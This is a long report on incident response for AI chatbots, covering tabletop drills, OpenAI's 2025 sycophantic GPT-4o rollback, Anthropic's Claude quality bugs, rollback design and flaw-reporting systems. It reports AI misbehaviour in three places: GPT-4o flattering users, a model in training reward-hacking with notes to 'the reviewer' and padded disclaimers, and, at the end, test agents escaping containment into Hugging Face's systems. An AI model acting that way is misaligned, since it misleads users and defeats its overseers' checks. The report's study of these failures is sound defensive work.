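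Simulation therefore seems to help in real work, but by less than knowledge tests would suggest. The comparison is rough because different studies measured different outcomes. In 405 of the studies, researchers tested a single group before and after training, so some of the improvement may have come from taking the test twice. Most importantly for incident response, the trainees practised clinical tasks with their hands, and talking through a rollback does not provide that kind of practice.

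*Effectiveness of Hospital Staff Mass-Casualty Incident Training Methods* (Hsu, Jenckes and colleagues, 2004) reviewed studies of hospital disaster training, which is closer to an incident exercise. Of the 21 studies that met the review's criteria, 17 examined disaster drills, four examined training with technology, and none examined tabletop exercises. The drills appeared to teach staff the procedures and to expose problems with command, communication and patient flow. However, most of the studies had serious flaws, and the review is more than twenty years old.

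In cybersecurity, much of the case for exercises rests on professional opinion. West and Gologorsky (2026), in *Train as you fight*, argue that government agencies need realistic exercises because plans and checklists do not expose their blind spots. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank ways of improving AI security, and incident response frameworks and playbooks came third for cost-effectiveness. Neither paper measures whether rehearsal helps a team handle its next incident faster.

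A controlled trial of these exercises would not be especially difficult. An industry group could randomly assign half of its members' help desks to a one-hour tabletop exercise, then send every help desk a test complaint a month later and time how long it takes to reach someone who can act. If 80 percent of the trained teams and 50 percent of the untrained ones managed this within 30 minutes, a trial with about 40 teams in each group would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The trial would cover only user reporting and triage, but those are the functions a tabletop exercise is most likely to improve.

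### What a discussion can find

The main objection to tabletop exercises is that they test whether people know the plan, not whether they can carry it out. An expert can describe a shutdown perfectly without having the password needed to carry it out. FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?* (2026) similarly argues that completed assessments cannot establish that defences and response procedures will work together. RAND's players could ask whether a large-scale shutdown was possible, but they could not find out by talking.

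The objection is correct, and a tabletop exercise can make matters worse, because a team that hears a confident but wrong answer, such as the Brindle engineer's rollback estimate, may postpone the drill that would have disproved it.

Teams can find many failures through discussion, with little effort and no technical test. CISA's first exercise took at least 200 hours of participants' time, and each of RAND's runs took about 25. A six-person company running a one-hour scenario would need six hours of staff time, plus preparation. A live drill would also have exposed Brindle's confusion over ownership, but engineers would first have had to build a faulty copy of the chatbot, and the drill would then have stalled while people argued over who was in charge.

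A facilitator can also have participants check some of their claims without touching the chatbot. For example, someone who says they would call the model's supplier dials the number in the plan, and someone who says the old prompt is in the archive opens the archive to find it. The scribe lists every claim that nobody can check in the room, and the team tests those claims in its next live drill.

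## OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update, April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within about five days. The update made ChatGPT flatter its users and tell them what they wanted to hear, a fault AI researchers call sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of its two postmortems, the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. As at Brindle, the service stayed available while its answers got worse.

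### The warning before release

OpenAI trains its models partly by rewarding answers that score well on several measures. For this update, it added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change looked beneficial when staff tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

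Before release, OpenAI tested the update on prepared questions, and the results generally looked good. Its safety evaluations mostly covered harm by malicious users, and none of the evaluations it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, which compares two versions on real users, the small group given the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well.

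The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because it measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn thumbs-up clicks. A model that had learned to flatter would do well in both the training and the test. In its shorter postmortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says it focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

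Accounts differ on how specific the testers' warning was. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and that some testers worried more about tone and style. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), cites three employees who said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the new version's sycophancy. If the employees are right, staff had identified the fault before launch, and either the decision-makers received a less specific warning or the warning failed to persuade them.

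Neither account identifies who made the final decision. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over behaviour problems, even when the only evidence is testers' opinions and the A/B results look good. For this commitment to work under pressure, testers need to know who must hear their objection and whether that person can overrule it.

### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained right away. One mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday, after two days of monitoring, staff could see that something was wrong. Sam Altman, the chief executive, publicly acknowledged the problem that day, according to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025).

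Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it started the full rollback, which took around 24 hours. Altman said on Tuesday afternoon that free users had the old version back and that he hoped paid users would follow later that day, Fortune reported. Everyone had the old version by late Tuesday, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo*.

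OpenAI took about three days from the start of the release to detect the problem. It changed the prompt within a day of that, but did not finish withdrawing the update until Tuesday. Its postmortems give days rather than clock times, so outsiders cannot time the response more precisely.

Willison (2025), a software developer, compared the system prompts from before and after Sunday's fix. The old prompt told the model to "match the user's vibe", and the new one told it to be direct and avoid flattery. An OpenAI employee at first blamed the old prompt, but OpenAI later said that the phrase was not the cause and that the new prompt was a temporary workaround. The company still credits the workaround with removing much of the harm, so responders at least partly contained the fault before they understood it.

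The version that OpenAI restored, a late-March update that staff called GG, had the same fault. Altman had written on Sunday that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG because going further back would have lost GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

They also found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025, three of whom died. They did not link each case to a version of the model, so it is impossible to tell from these cases whether restoring an older version would have helped. The cases still illustrate why a team should test whether the version it plans to restore has the same fault.

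### How a rollback works

A chatbot's behaviour depends on more than its model. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) defines behaviour as a function B(c) of the configuration c = (k, d, f, θ, p, e), where the letters stand for the code, the data, the rules for transforming that data, the model's weights, the prompt, and the computing environment. A team that wants to restore earlier behaviour therefore needs a record of all six.

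A chatbot team needs to save the weights, system prompt, safety filters, tools and retrieved documents as one numbered release. If an update changes all five and an engineer under pressure restores only the weights, the old model runs with a prompt written for the new one. There are 32 combinations of old and new parts, and the team has probably tested only two, the complete old release and the complete new one.

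Sometimes the team should leave one part out of a rollback. If Brindle has added a recall notice for a dangerous kettle since the last release, restoring the old documents would remove the notice. The team can keep the new documents, but their combination with the restored parts is untested, so the team must check it before customers use it.

#### Releasing in stages

With a staged release, a rollback affects fewer users. Engineers first give the new version to a small share of users, called a canary group, and expand it only if nothing goes wrong. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends starting with 5 to 10 percent of traffic and watching latency, errors and user feedback for 24 to 48 hours. If users become less satisfied or more answers fail the tests, the team rolls back immediately.

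OpenAI also watched its update for two days, but only after everyone had it. According to the shorter postmortem, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Releasing the update to five percent of them, or 25 million people, would probably have produced the same complaints while sparing everyone else. But the update might have passed a canary release judged by user ratings alone, as it passed the A/B test. The team also needs a measure that the model did not train on, such as a fixed set of questions about bad ideas, with graders counting how often the model praises them.

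#### Switching back and checking

If the old version is still running, switching back can be quick because engineers only have to redirect users' requests. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) describes safety filters that work this way, with several versions running side by side, and engineers can return customers to an earlier one at once.

Keeping a spare copy of a large model is much more expensive, since it occupies processors that could be serving users. Without one, engineers have to load the old weights onto the servers in batches. In a hypothetical case where a company can spare 5 percent of its servers at a time and each batch takes an hour to reload and check, the rollback takes 20 hours. The only reason OpenAI gave for its rollback taking 24 hours was that it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

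The team then has to confirm that users are getting the old version. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording the model, prompt, tool connection and policy versions with every interaction, which lets staff search for requests that still reach the new release. They also need to check the model names that outside developers use. The Decoder reported that "chatgpt-4o-latest" always pointed to the newest ChatGPT model, so developers who used that name received OpenAI's changes without choosing them.

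Correct version labels do not guarantee that a restored chatbot will behave as it did before. *Beyond the Parameter Monolith* (2026) distinguishes selecting an older set of files from reproducing its output, which also depends on settings and hardware. The last check is therefore to ask the restored chatbot questions and compare its answers with those saved when that version was last in use.

A company can also send only some requests back to the old model. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested this by redirecting the 10 percent of requests on which the new model seemed most likely to do worse. Only one of the three updates it highlights clearly benefited, by 1.8 percentage points. The other two did not, because the old model got some questions wrong that the new one had answered correctly. When an update causes a model to give dangerous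 advice, a partial rollback is hard to justify unless the team can reliably identify the affected questions.

### Steps short of withdrawal

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes steps that a company can take when a released model turns out to be dangerous. The paper is about catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone design a pathogen, but the same steps apply to smaller failures. The table applies each group of steps to Brindle's missing safety warnings.

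| Group | Example | Effect at Brindle |
|---|---|---|
| User-based restrictions | Block some users, or admit only approved ones | Little, since any customer could get a bad answer |
| Access frequency limits | Cap the number of questions per hour | Fewer bad answers, but still one in five |
| Capability or feature restrictions | Filter the model's output | Stops repair answers that lack the warning |
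| Use case restrictions | Forbid high-stakes uses | Stops all repair answers |
| Shutdown | Remove the model from service | Stops all answers, including harmless ones |

OpenAI had fewer good options in April 2025. The flattery could appear in any conversation, so blocking particular users or topics would have missed most of it. A filter would have had to distinguish deserved from undeserved praise. OpenAI first rewrote the system prompt. This step is not in the 2023 list, although it is probably the easiest to try and the quickest to reverse.

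O'Brien and colleagues want companies to decide in advance what triggers each step and who may order it. In one of their invented cases, a model starts giving answers unrelated to users' questions. When users mark more than 3 percent of answers as unsatisfactory, software automatically cuts off everyone except essential customers. The security team's leader then shuts the model down at five in the morning without waking the chief executive, because the written plan allows it. That trigger would suit a model that gives irrelevant answers, but it could easily have missed the flattery in OpenAI's update, which many users liked.

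They also recommend agreeing on fallbacks with customers whose work depends on the model. A hospital, for example, might switch to an older model, ordinary software or human staff. Contracts should allow for such switches, because a company that has promised constant availability might bring back a dangerous model too soon. Returning the model to service needs separate approval, ideally after outside testing.

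*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) repeats the scheme and stresses that it depends on thresholds and continuous logging. There is still little evidence on which steps work best. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) collected 9,705 entries from three public incident databases and added "Corrective & Restrictive Actions" to an existing list of ways to reduce AI risks. Their data come from media articles about what organisations reportedly did, and the study did not check whether the organisations took those actions or whether the actions helped.

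### What a rollback cannot undo

A rollback changes how the system behaves from then on, but some effects of the faulty version remain, and the team has to find and repair them separately.

#### Actions by agents

*Revisable by Design* (2026) separates what an agent knows from what it has changed in the world. Engineers can always delete the agent's recent context, but they can reverse only some of its actions. For example, if Brindle's chatbot can issue refunds, restoring last week's version will not recover money it has already refunded.

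In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) rated 536 tools that agents can use. They judged that 203 can change something, and put 115 of those in their least reversible class. Sufi reviewed 148 of the draft ratings with AI assistance, keeping 75, changing 67 to less reversible and changing six to more reversible. The true share of tools in the least reversible class could therefore be higher, though it depends heavily on what a reviewer counts as undoing an action. For instance, a company can delete a public message, but people may already have read it.

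Restoring a saved copy can also cause damage. In experiments, an agent edited a file, and someone else then made a legitimate change to it. Restoring the whole file removed both edits. Merging the versions preserved the later change when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, but overlapping edits needed another solution.

An agent restored to an earlier point may also repeat an action because it has no record of doing it. *Always-On Agents* (2026) recommends linking every outside action to the records that led to it, so that staff who find a bad record can trace its consequences. Only 27 of the 435 works it surveyed offer any rollback mechanism. Some newer systems store a reversing action alongside each change, such as a cancellation for each order. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares several of these systems and finds that all of them still need someone to deal with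 effects that have reached outside services.

#### Saved memories

Many chatbots save notes about their users and read them in later conversations. Suppose Brindle's chatbot does this, and the faulty version saves a flattering note that a customer is a skilled electrician. The restored version will still read that note and may leave out the warning to unplug the microwave.

OpenAI said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. Its postmortems do not mention checking the memories that ChatGPT saved while the update was live. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (2026) describes a way to make such checks easier. The system keeps long-term knowledge only in numbered versions that staff have evaluated, so staff can restore an earlier version.

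#### Copies and customers outside the company's control

A company that has published a model's weights cannot take back the copies people have downloaded. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their scheme because developers have almost no way to enforce its restrictions on them.

Customers may also depend on the version that the company wants to withdraw. A developer might have rewritten a product around its new abilities, and the old model may fail at tasks the product now relies on. The dependence can be emotional too. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, describes a study in which some users grieved when an AI companion's personality changed. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a less flattering model in August 2025, some users told the company they felt they had lost a friend. Withdrawing a faulty version does more harm the longer it has been in use, which is a good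 reason to withdraw it early.

### A rollback during training

Rolling back is much simpler before a model has any users. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Staff had seen signs of reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing the task properly. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that never mentioned a reviewer. It also added excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty.

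Anthropic returned to a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before it learned this behaviour, and changed the training tasks, because repeating the same training would probably have produced the same result. The company lost three days of work, but no customer had come to rely on the discarded version.

Staff could choose the right checkpoint only if they knew when the behaviour began, because a checkpoint saved after that would have contained the fault, much as GG did. A training team therefore needs to save checkpoints frequently and keep records of what the model wrote between them.

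The rollback did not fix Anthropic's wider problem with faulty training tasks. By spring, the company was producing tasks faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes to them for about a month and flagged problems in more than 10 percent. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors as false alarms. Staff at OpenAI also set aside a correct warning, but theirs came from human testers at a time when the numbers looked good.

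### A drill based on the case

OpenAI did not say in either postmortem whether it had rehearsed a rollback. Brindle could rehearse one by giving real customers a harmless update that ends every answer with "Happy cooking", which would let anyone see which version wrote an answer. The controllers would then pretend that this version also flatters customers into attempting dangerous repairs, and the team would have to actually remove the update.

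**Trigger.** At 10:00 the controllers show the team a chart of rising customer ratings. At 10:05 a tester writes that the new version seems too eager to please. At 10:15 the help desk forwards a complaint that the chatbot praised a customer's plan to open up a microwave. Brindle's rule requires a decision within ten minutes of a tester's objection or a report of dangerous advice, regardless of the ratings. The ten minutes start at 10:05, so a team that waits for the complaint has no time left when it arrives.

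The head of customer service normally decides whether to roll back an update, but the controllers declare them unreachable. The deputy must choose between rolling back, taking a milder step and leaving the update in place, and must write down the reason. If the deputy leaves it in place, the controllers record a failed decision and use a contingency inject to order the rollback.

Brindle can set time limits based on the harm it is willing to risk. Its earlier fault produced 12 bad answers an hour. If the company wants no more than six after the first warning, it has 30 minutes to contain the problem, perhaps by switching off repair answers. It might allow two hours for the full rollback, because once the problem is contained customers are safe but cannot get help with repairs.

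Staff check that the versions of the weights, prompt, filters, tools and documents in the logs match the saved release. They then ask 149 repair questions through the public chat page. No answer should end with "Happy cooking", and every answer should tell the customer to unplug the machine. If 2 percent of requests still reached the new version, or 2 percent of answers lacked the warning, 149 questions would have a 95 percent chance of revealing the problem, provided that they reach the servers at random.

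The team also looks for anything the new version left behind. Before the drill, the controllers use a test account to create a dummy refund and a saved note saying that the customer is a skilled electrician. Staff have to find both using the records of what the new version did.

The team passes if it meets all three time limits, gets 149 correct answers, finds both leftovers and needs no help from the controllers. The controllers score each part separately.

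In a second run, the controllers can announce that the previous release has the same fault. The team then has to either go back further and lose something useful, such as support for a new oven, or keep repair answers switched off until engineers have fixed the current version. OpenAI faced a similar choice over GG, and Brindle would do better to discuss it before a real incident.

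## Anthropic's degraded Claude answers, August and September 2025

In August 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had three unrelated faults at the same time, whereas OpenAI had one faulty update to withdraw that April. Users complained about worse answers for weeks before Anthropic's engineers found the causes. The models had not changed. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which Anthropic published that September, describes bugs in the infrastructure that runs them.

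The complaints began in early August. At first, staff could not distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. They opened an investigation only in late August, after the complaints had persisted and become more frequent. Anthropic notices outages far sooner. Its *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) reports that about 10 percent of requests to Sonnet and Opus models began returning errors at 17:23 UTC on 16 June 2026, and that the company posted a public notice at 17:29. In August 2025, Claude kept answering, so a count of failed requests would have looked normal.

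### Three bugs at once

Sonnet, Opus and Haiku are Claude models of different sizes. Anthropic published the share of requests affected for only one of the bugs.

| Bug | Began | Known extent | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16 percent in the worst hour | New routing rules from 4 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4; no share given | Rollback by 2 September |
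| Compiler bug | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3; no share given | Rollbacks on 4 and 12 September, then new code |

The routing error sent some ordinary Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic was preparing for inputs of up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words). On 29 August, a routine change to how requests were spread across servers made this much more common, and the worst hour was on 31 August. Anthropic evaluated its systems regularly but not continuously in production. A test would not have detected the error if it happened to reach a correctly configured server.

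The corrupted output came from a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a user who asked a question in English might see a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer. Engineers have since added a check for unexpected characters to the release process.

Anthropic may have caught part of this bug early. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, Willison quotes an earlier notice in which Anthropic said it had rolled back a faulty Opus 4.1 release on 28 August, after 56.5 hours. The dates match those of the corrupted output. If it was the same fault, Sonnet 4 users had it for five more days, which Anthropic would have prevented by checking which other models had received the release.

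An earlier workaround had hidden the compiler bug. A language model gives every possible next token a probability and then picks one at random, usually one of the most probable. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared from the list because different steps of the calculation used numbers of different precision, so they added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote the code, believed they had fixed the cause, and removed the workaround. This exposed a deeper fault in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. To save time, the servers used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and the compiler bug sometimes made that method return completely wrong results.

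It did so only for certain models and certain numbers of requests processed together. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the fault could change when engineers switched on their debugging tools. They never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there anyway. They then switched to an exact method, which was slightly slower.

Before each release, Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and tried changes on a small group of users. These checks missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For example, a model may write a syntax error, see the program fail and correct it, and a benchmark that scores only the finished program will record a success.

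### Why the complaints contradicted each other

At the end of August, Opus users were seeing fewer corrupted answers while the routing error was getting worse for Sonnet users. Customers who used Claude through Amazon's cloud service had neither the corrupted output nor the compiler bug, and at most 0.18 percent of their Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. Many other people saw no problem. Any single cause an engineer proposed would have been inconsistent with some of the complaints. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's routing change because the change seemed routine.

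Even a single fault can be hard to detect from complaints while it is small. Suppose a company answers 100,000 requests a day, and users complain about one good answer in 1,000 and one bad answer in 50. On a normal day it receives about 100 complaints, give or take 10. If 0.8 percent of answers go bad, it receives about 115, which could easily be chance. If 16 percent go bad, it receives about 404. Over a week, the smaller fault would produce about 806 complaints instead of the usual 700, give or take 26. That difference would reveal the fault, but only if nothing else changed, and complaints also rise after a new release or a critical news story.

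Engineers also had trouble seeing the bad answers. Anthropic's privacy controls limit when they may read users' conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback. Opening more conversations at random would have been a poor solution, because at the initial rate an engineer would have had to read 125 Sonnet 4 requests, on average, to find one that had gone to the wrong server. When a user submits a bad answer as feedback, the engineer gets a relevant example and easier access to it.

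Anthropic told users little during this period. The status notices in its *Model output quality* (2025) described two of the bugs on 9 September, after the company had fixed them, and announced the full postmortem on 17 September. In *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025), an angry customer objects that people were paying $200 a month during weeks of silence. The same customer describes Opus 4.1 losing track of a 7,000-word document after 2,000 words. This may have been one of the three bugs, another fault, or an ordinary failure of the model, and an engineer cannot tell which without a transcript and the time of the conversation.

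### What a random sample can find

A company can grade a random sample of its traffic to look for bad answers without waiting for complaints. If a share *p* of answers is bad, the chance that a sample of *n* includes at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At the routing error's initial 0.8 percent, the company would need to sample ln 0.05 / ln 0.992, or about 373 answers, for a 95 percent chance of including a bad one, and an automatic grader could easily handle that many.

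But the grader also has to recognise the bad answer. If it recognises only one in ten, which is plausible when most of a model's mistakes are hidden, the share it can detect falls to 0.08 percent and the required sample size rises to about 3,740.

False alarms make this much harder. If the grader also wrongly fails 1 percent of good answers, it flags about 37 good answers and three bad ones in a sample of 3,740. Nobody would declare an incident over 40 flags instead of the usual 37. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change at the 5 percent significance level, the company would have to grade about 310,000 answers from before the fault and as many from after it. At the peak of 16 percent, about 1,300 from each period would be enough. A monitor like this could have confirmed the problem at the end of August but would probably have missed it at the beginning.

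#### Faults that hit the same users repeatedly

Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so a user whose request reached the wrong server was likely to get the same server for follow-up questions. An average over all traffic can't show that bad answers are concentrated among a few users. Suppose 1,000 users send 100 requests each, and 800 of the 100,000 answers, or 0.8 percent, are bad. If the bad answers fall at random, about 55 percent of users get at least one, and only about one in 700 gets five or more. If the routing is completely sticky, eight users get only bad answers and the other 992 get none.

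The real incident fell between these extremes. About 30 percent of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server, and some had many more.

Counting flags by user reveals the sticky fault even with the weak grader. The grader flags about ten of an affected user's 100 answers, compared with one of anyone else's. An alarm set at seven flags would catch about seven of the eight affected users and go off for fewer than one unaffected user in 10,000. The company would have to grade all 100,000 answers, far fewer than the 620,000 needed to detect the change in the average. It could also count flags by server, which would point more directly to the cause without tracking individual users.

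### The next postmortem, April 2026

Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous testing in production and better tools for investigating complaints without giving up privacy. Seven months later it published another postmortem on answer quality, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Three changes had again overlapped, and the complaints suggested a general, inconsistent decline.

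This time the company could immediately rule out the infrastructure that had failed in 2025. The faults were in the product built around the model. On 4 March 2026, Anthropic had reduced Claude Code's default reasoning time to shorten users' waits, and it reversed the decision on 7 April. On 26 March it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from any session left idle for over an hour. A bug cleared the reasoning on every later turn as well, so Claude kept losing the record of why it was doing things. Engineers fixed the bug on 10 April. On 16 April Anthropic added a system prompt instruction to keep final responses to 100 words unless a task needed more, and it withdrew the instruction on 20 April. Brindle's invented incident began with almost the same change.

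Existing tests had missed or underestimated all three problems. The memory bug passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. An internal experiment with message queues and a change in how Claude Code displays reasoning, both unrelated to the bug, made it hard to reproduce. The display change hid it in most sessions. The instruction to keep answers short had passed weeks of testing. Engineers found its effect, a 3 percent drop on one evaluation, only when they removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests.

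That last discovery was an improvement on 2025 because staff found the damage within four days by testing, although they were already investigating complaints. Anthropic now runs broad evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It also wants more of its staff to use the public version, and plans to release riskier changes gradually.

Communication had improved less. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes users reporting very different symptoms, and Fortune covered the backlash nine days before the postmortem in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026). LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argues that developers need to hear about a problem while it is happening, and that many had assumed the fault was their own. People who blame themselves are less likely to report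 a problem, so a company that stays silent can also lose evidence. Anthropic says that users who sent feedback or posted examples its engineers could reproduce ultimately made the repairs possible.

### The path of a user report

A complaint can reach a company through a feedback button, a support ticket, a social media post or an outside researcher, and each route tends to lose different information.

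The button is attached to the conversation, so it can give engineers the transcript, but a click doesn't show what went wrong and often goes into a database. A support ticket includes an explanation and a way to reply, but it may not include the conversation, and the first person to read it may send it to the wrong team, as happened at Brindle. Social media is quick and public, but a screenshot rarely identifies the model version. An outside researcher may write a careful account with steps to reproduce the fault but not know where to send it.

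*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found little consistency. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Many AI researchers did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting systems. Developers told the team that, besides the model's name, they also need its version, the user's location and how the user reached the model. Most forms had a field only for the name or left further details to a free-text box. Those details would have helped in August 2025, when the corrupted output appeared on Anthropic's own service but not on other companies' platforms.

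Staff then have to group the duplicates. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many. The practical danger in triage is grouping reports by the wrong feature. If Anthropic's staff had put every complaint that "Claude got worse" into one ticket, they would have mixed three causes. Sorting by model, platform and start date would have separated them better. The team should also keep the date of every duplicate, since a sudden rise in reports may be the best clue to which change caused the fault.

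Each report needs a link to its transcript, preferably one the product creates automatically. Developers asked Longpre and colleagues for this because users may not know how to find a session identifier. Replying to the user lets staff ask what the user expected and, later, whether the repair worked. A company cannot ask an anonymous reporter these questions unless it provides a private way to answer.

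### A shared system for reporting flaws

In 2025, Shayne Longpre of MIT and colleagues at Stanford and other institutions proposed a common way for outsiders to report flaws in AI systems. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes the proposal's three parts. Researchers would use a standard report template and follow rules such as doing no harm to users. AI companies would promise not to sue good-faith researchers or ban their accounts. A shared coordination centre would pass reports to every affected company and track how each one responded.

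The centre is meant for flaws that several systems share, such as a prompt that defeats the safeguards of many models. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests letting organisations subscribe to tags, so that Meta, for example, would receive every report about its Llama 3.3 model. This would have helped little with the Claude bugs, which came from one company's servers, but a standard report template with fields for the platform and version might have helped.

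FLARE-AI is the same group's attempt to build such a system. Reporters first state whether harm has already happened, whether somebody could exploit the flaw, and whether the report involves child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal even to submit as evidence. FLARE-AI directs people with such material to the proper authorities. Other reporters must fill in six fields and may fill in up to 30. The demonstration version that Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre released in July 2026 delivers reports to only a few organisations (*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, 2026).

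One obvious objection to an easier form is that it brings in more reports, which somebody has to read. Sidhu and colleagues warn that a broader duty to report would add to the burden on both sides, particularly if people review every report by hand. False reports add to the work, and Willison notes that complaints about declining model quality often prove unfounded. Sending one report to many companies also multiplies the time lost if it is wrong. If 12 companies each spend 20 minutes on a false report, they lose four hours in total to something that may have taken the sender five minutes. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that people could abuse the distribution system if it lacks proper access controls.

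These burdens are a better reason to sort reports well than to make them hard to send. Zhu and colleagues estimate that notifying a dozen organisations separately could take a researcher a day or more. That much work also discourages honest researchers, and it doesn't reliably stop people who enjoy making trouble. Standard fields also let software group reports before a person reads them. It is still unknown whether this saves more time than the extra reports take up, and Longpre and colleagues leave measuring FLARE-AI's effect on reporting rates and triage to future work.

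Complaints that are weak evidence individually can also be useful together. In the example of 100,000 requests a day, most complaints are about good answers even after the fault begins, but the weekly total still reveals the fault. A company that discarded every complaint it couldn't confirm would lose that evidence.

### A test with seeded reports

Brindle could test its reporting channels by planting 100 reports over four weeks, 25 through each of four channels. In each channel, 20 reports describe a fault and five complain about good answers. The controllers vary the wording and send some reports at night and on weekends. For this test, an owner is anyone authorised to disable repair answers.

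The controllers first create conversations in test accounts and insert prepared bad answers, so that staff can find a transcript for each fault report and no customer sees the advice. Each report mentions a different invented serial number so that the controllers can trace it afterwards without alerting the staff. The two faults reported are a missing instruction to unplug the machine and advice from an outdated manual.

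A false public post about dangerous advice could frighten real customers, so the controllers insert most of the social media reports directly into the tool that staff use to follow posts. They can make one harmless public post, perhaps about an answer containing a Thai word, to check that the tool picks it up. For the researcher channel, they recruit people outside the company without telling them where to write, and start timing when these people begin looking for an address.

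When a report reaches an owner, a controller stops the timer and tells the owner that it is a test, before anyone switches off the chatbot. The owner doesn't tell the people earlier in the chain. The controllers also remove the planted reports from the complaint totals, and pause the test if staff fall behind on real complaints.

The table gives invented results for the 80 reports that describe faults.

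| Channel | Reached an owner within 30 minutes | Reached an owner within 24 hours | Had a transcript attached | Sender heard the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback button | 0 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Help desk | 14 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Social media | 1 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Outside researcher | 2 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 11 of 20 |

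Only 41 of the 80 reports reached an owner within a day. Brindle should count the reports that arrive within a time limit rather than average delivery times, because an average leaves out reports that never arrive, and a channel that lost its 17 slowest reports would look very fast. Twenty reports are enough to show that a channel is badly broken, but not to prove that it works well. Even if all 20 arrived, the true delivery rate could be as low as 86 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

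The controllers score grouping separately. Good triage produces two groups, one for each fault. A single group called "bad repair advice" would hide one of the faults, and 80 separate tickets would overwhelm the owner. The controllers also record how many of the 20 unfounded complaints reached an owner and how long staff spent on them. If Brindle later makes reporting easier, it can repeat the test to see whether the extra reports delay the handling of serious ones.

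In these results, almost nobody reads the reports sent through the button, which all include transcripts, while help-desk staff read complaints that almost never include one. Brindle could fix much of this by having the button display a short code and having help-desk staff ask for it. The agent who received the microwave complaint could then have opened the chat at 10:40.

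## OpenAI's missed warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped their containment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were working as agents on ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI's staff had better evidence of a problem than Anthropic's staff had during the Claude faults of 2025, when they had only vague and contradictory complaints. OpenAI's staff saw agents breaking their limits three times before the intrusion, and each time the work continued or soon resumed.

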